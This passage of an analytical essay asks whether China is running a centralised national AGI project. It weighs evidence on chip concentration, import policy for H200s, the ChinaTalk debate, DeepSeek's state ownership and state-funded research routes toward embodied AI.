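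ChinaTalk reached a different conclusion in early 2025. It staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic, judged the sceptic's case stronger, and found no "moonshot" project and no centralised push. Part of the disagreement is over how to translate a Chinese term. Johnson translates it as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and ChinaTalk cites a party newspaper article that explained it in this more modest sense. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes later policy language that calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" alongside several other fields of AI.

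Chip evidence can be used to test whether Chinese leaders have gathered chips for one project, but not to settle what they mean by a phrase. Johnson's account could be true even if they haven't gathered chips this way. He describes a system in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance develop and apply the technology. That system would produce many buyers, many sites and a lot of subsidised construction, which is close to what the sceptic also expects. The evidence through 2026, including a largest known site with a few per cent of the country's chips and a roughly equal split of H200s, is evidence against a single central cluster, but much weaker evidence against AGI as a long-term national goal.

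The two sides in ChinaTalk's debate also disagreed about why China had no clusters of 100,000 chips. The believer argued that export controls had left China short of chips. The sceptic replied that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024 but had spread them thinly, because no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them in one place. Events have since weakened both positions. A machine with 100,000 Chinese-made cards opened in Zhengzhou in July 2026, so somebody was willing to pay for one. But Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland, which a shortage of chips can't explain. Beijing more likely wanted to protect the market for Huawei's chips, and a government determined to train the largest possible model right away would probably have let the H200s in.

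The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its computing power better than the United States. According to the end-2025 estimates, all the chips inside China, at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, would only just have matched what OpenAI was using. Matching the half that OpenAI devoted to research and development would have taken nearly half of China's stock. Moving that many chips to one developer would have disrupted most of the country's AI companies, so outsiders would have had a good chance of noticing.

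Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with investors expecting long-term state support. State ownership would make it easier to give the company other firms' chips, although there is no public evidence that this has happened. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that a radical centralisation of resources and a change in official statements could together signal a new policy. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) outlines three possible futures, including one in which a powerful Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries. In that case, outsiders would have no released model to study, so evidence about chips would matter more than it does now.

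Analysts looking for one large cluster could also miss a different kind of national effort. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI in which AI systems learn by acting in the real world. If such research needs fewer chips than training the largest language models, the Chinese government could pursue AGI seriously without large chip purchases or a large cluster.
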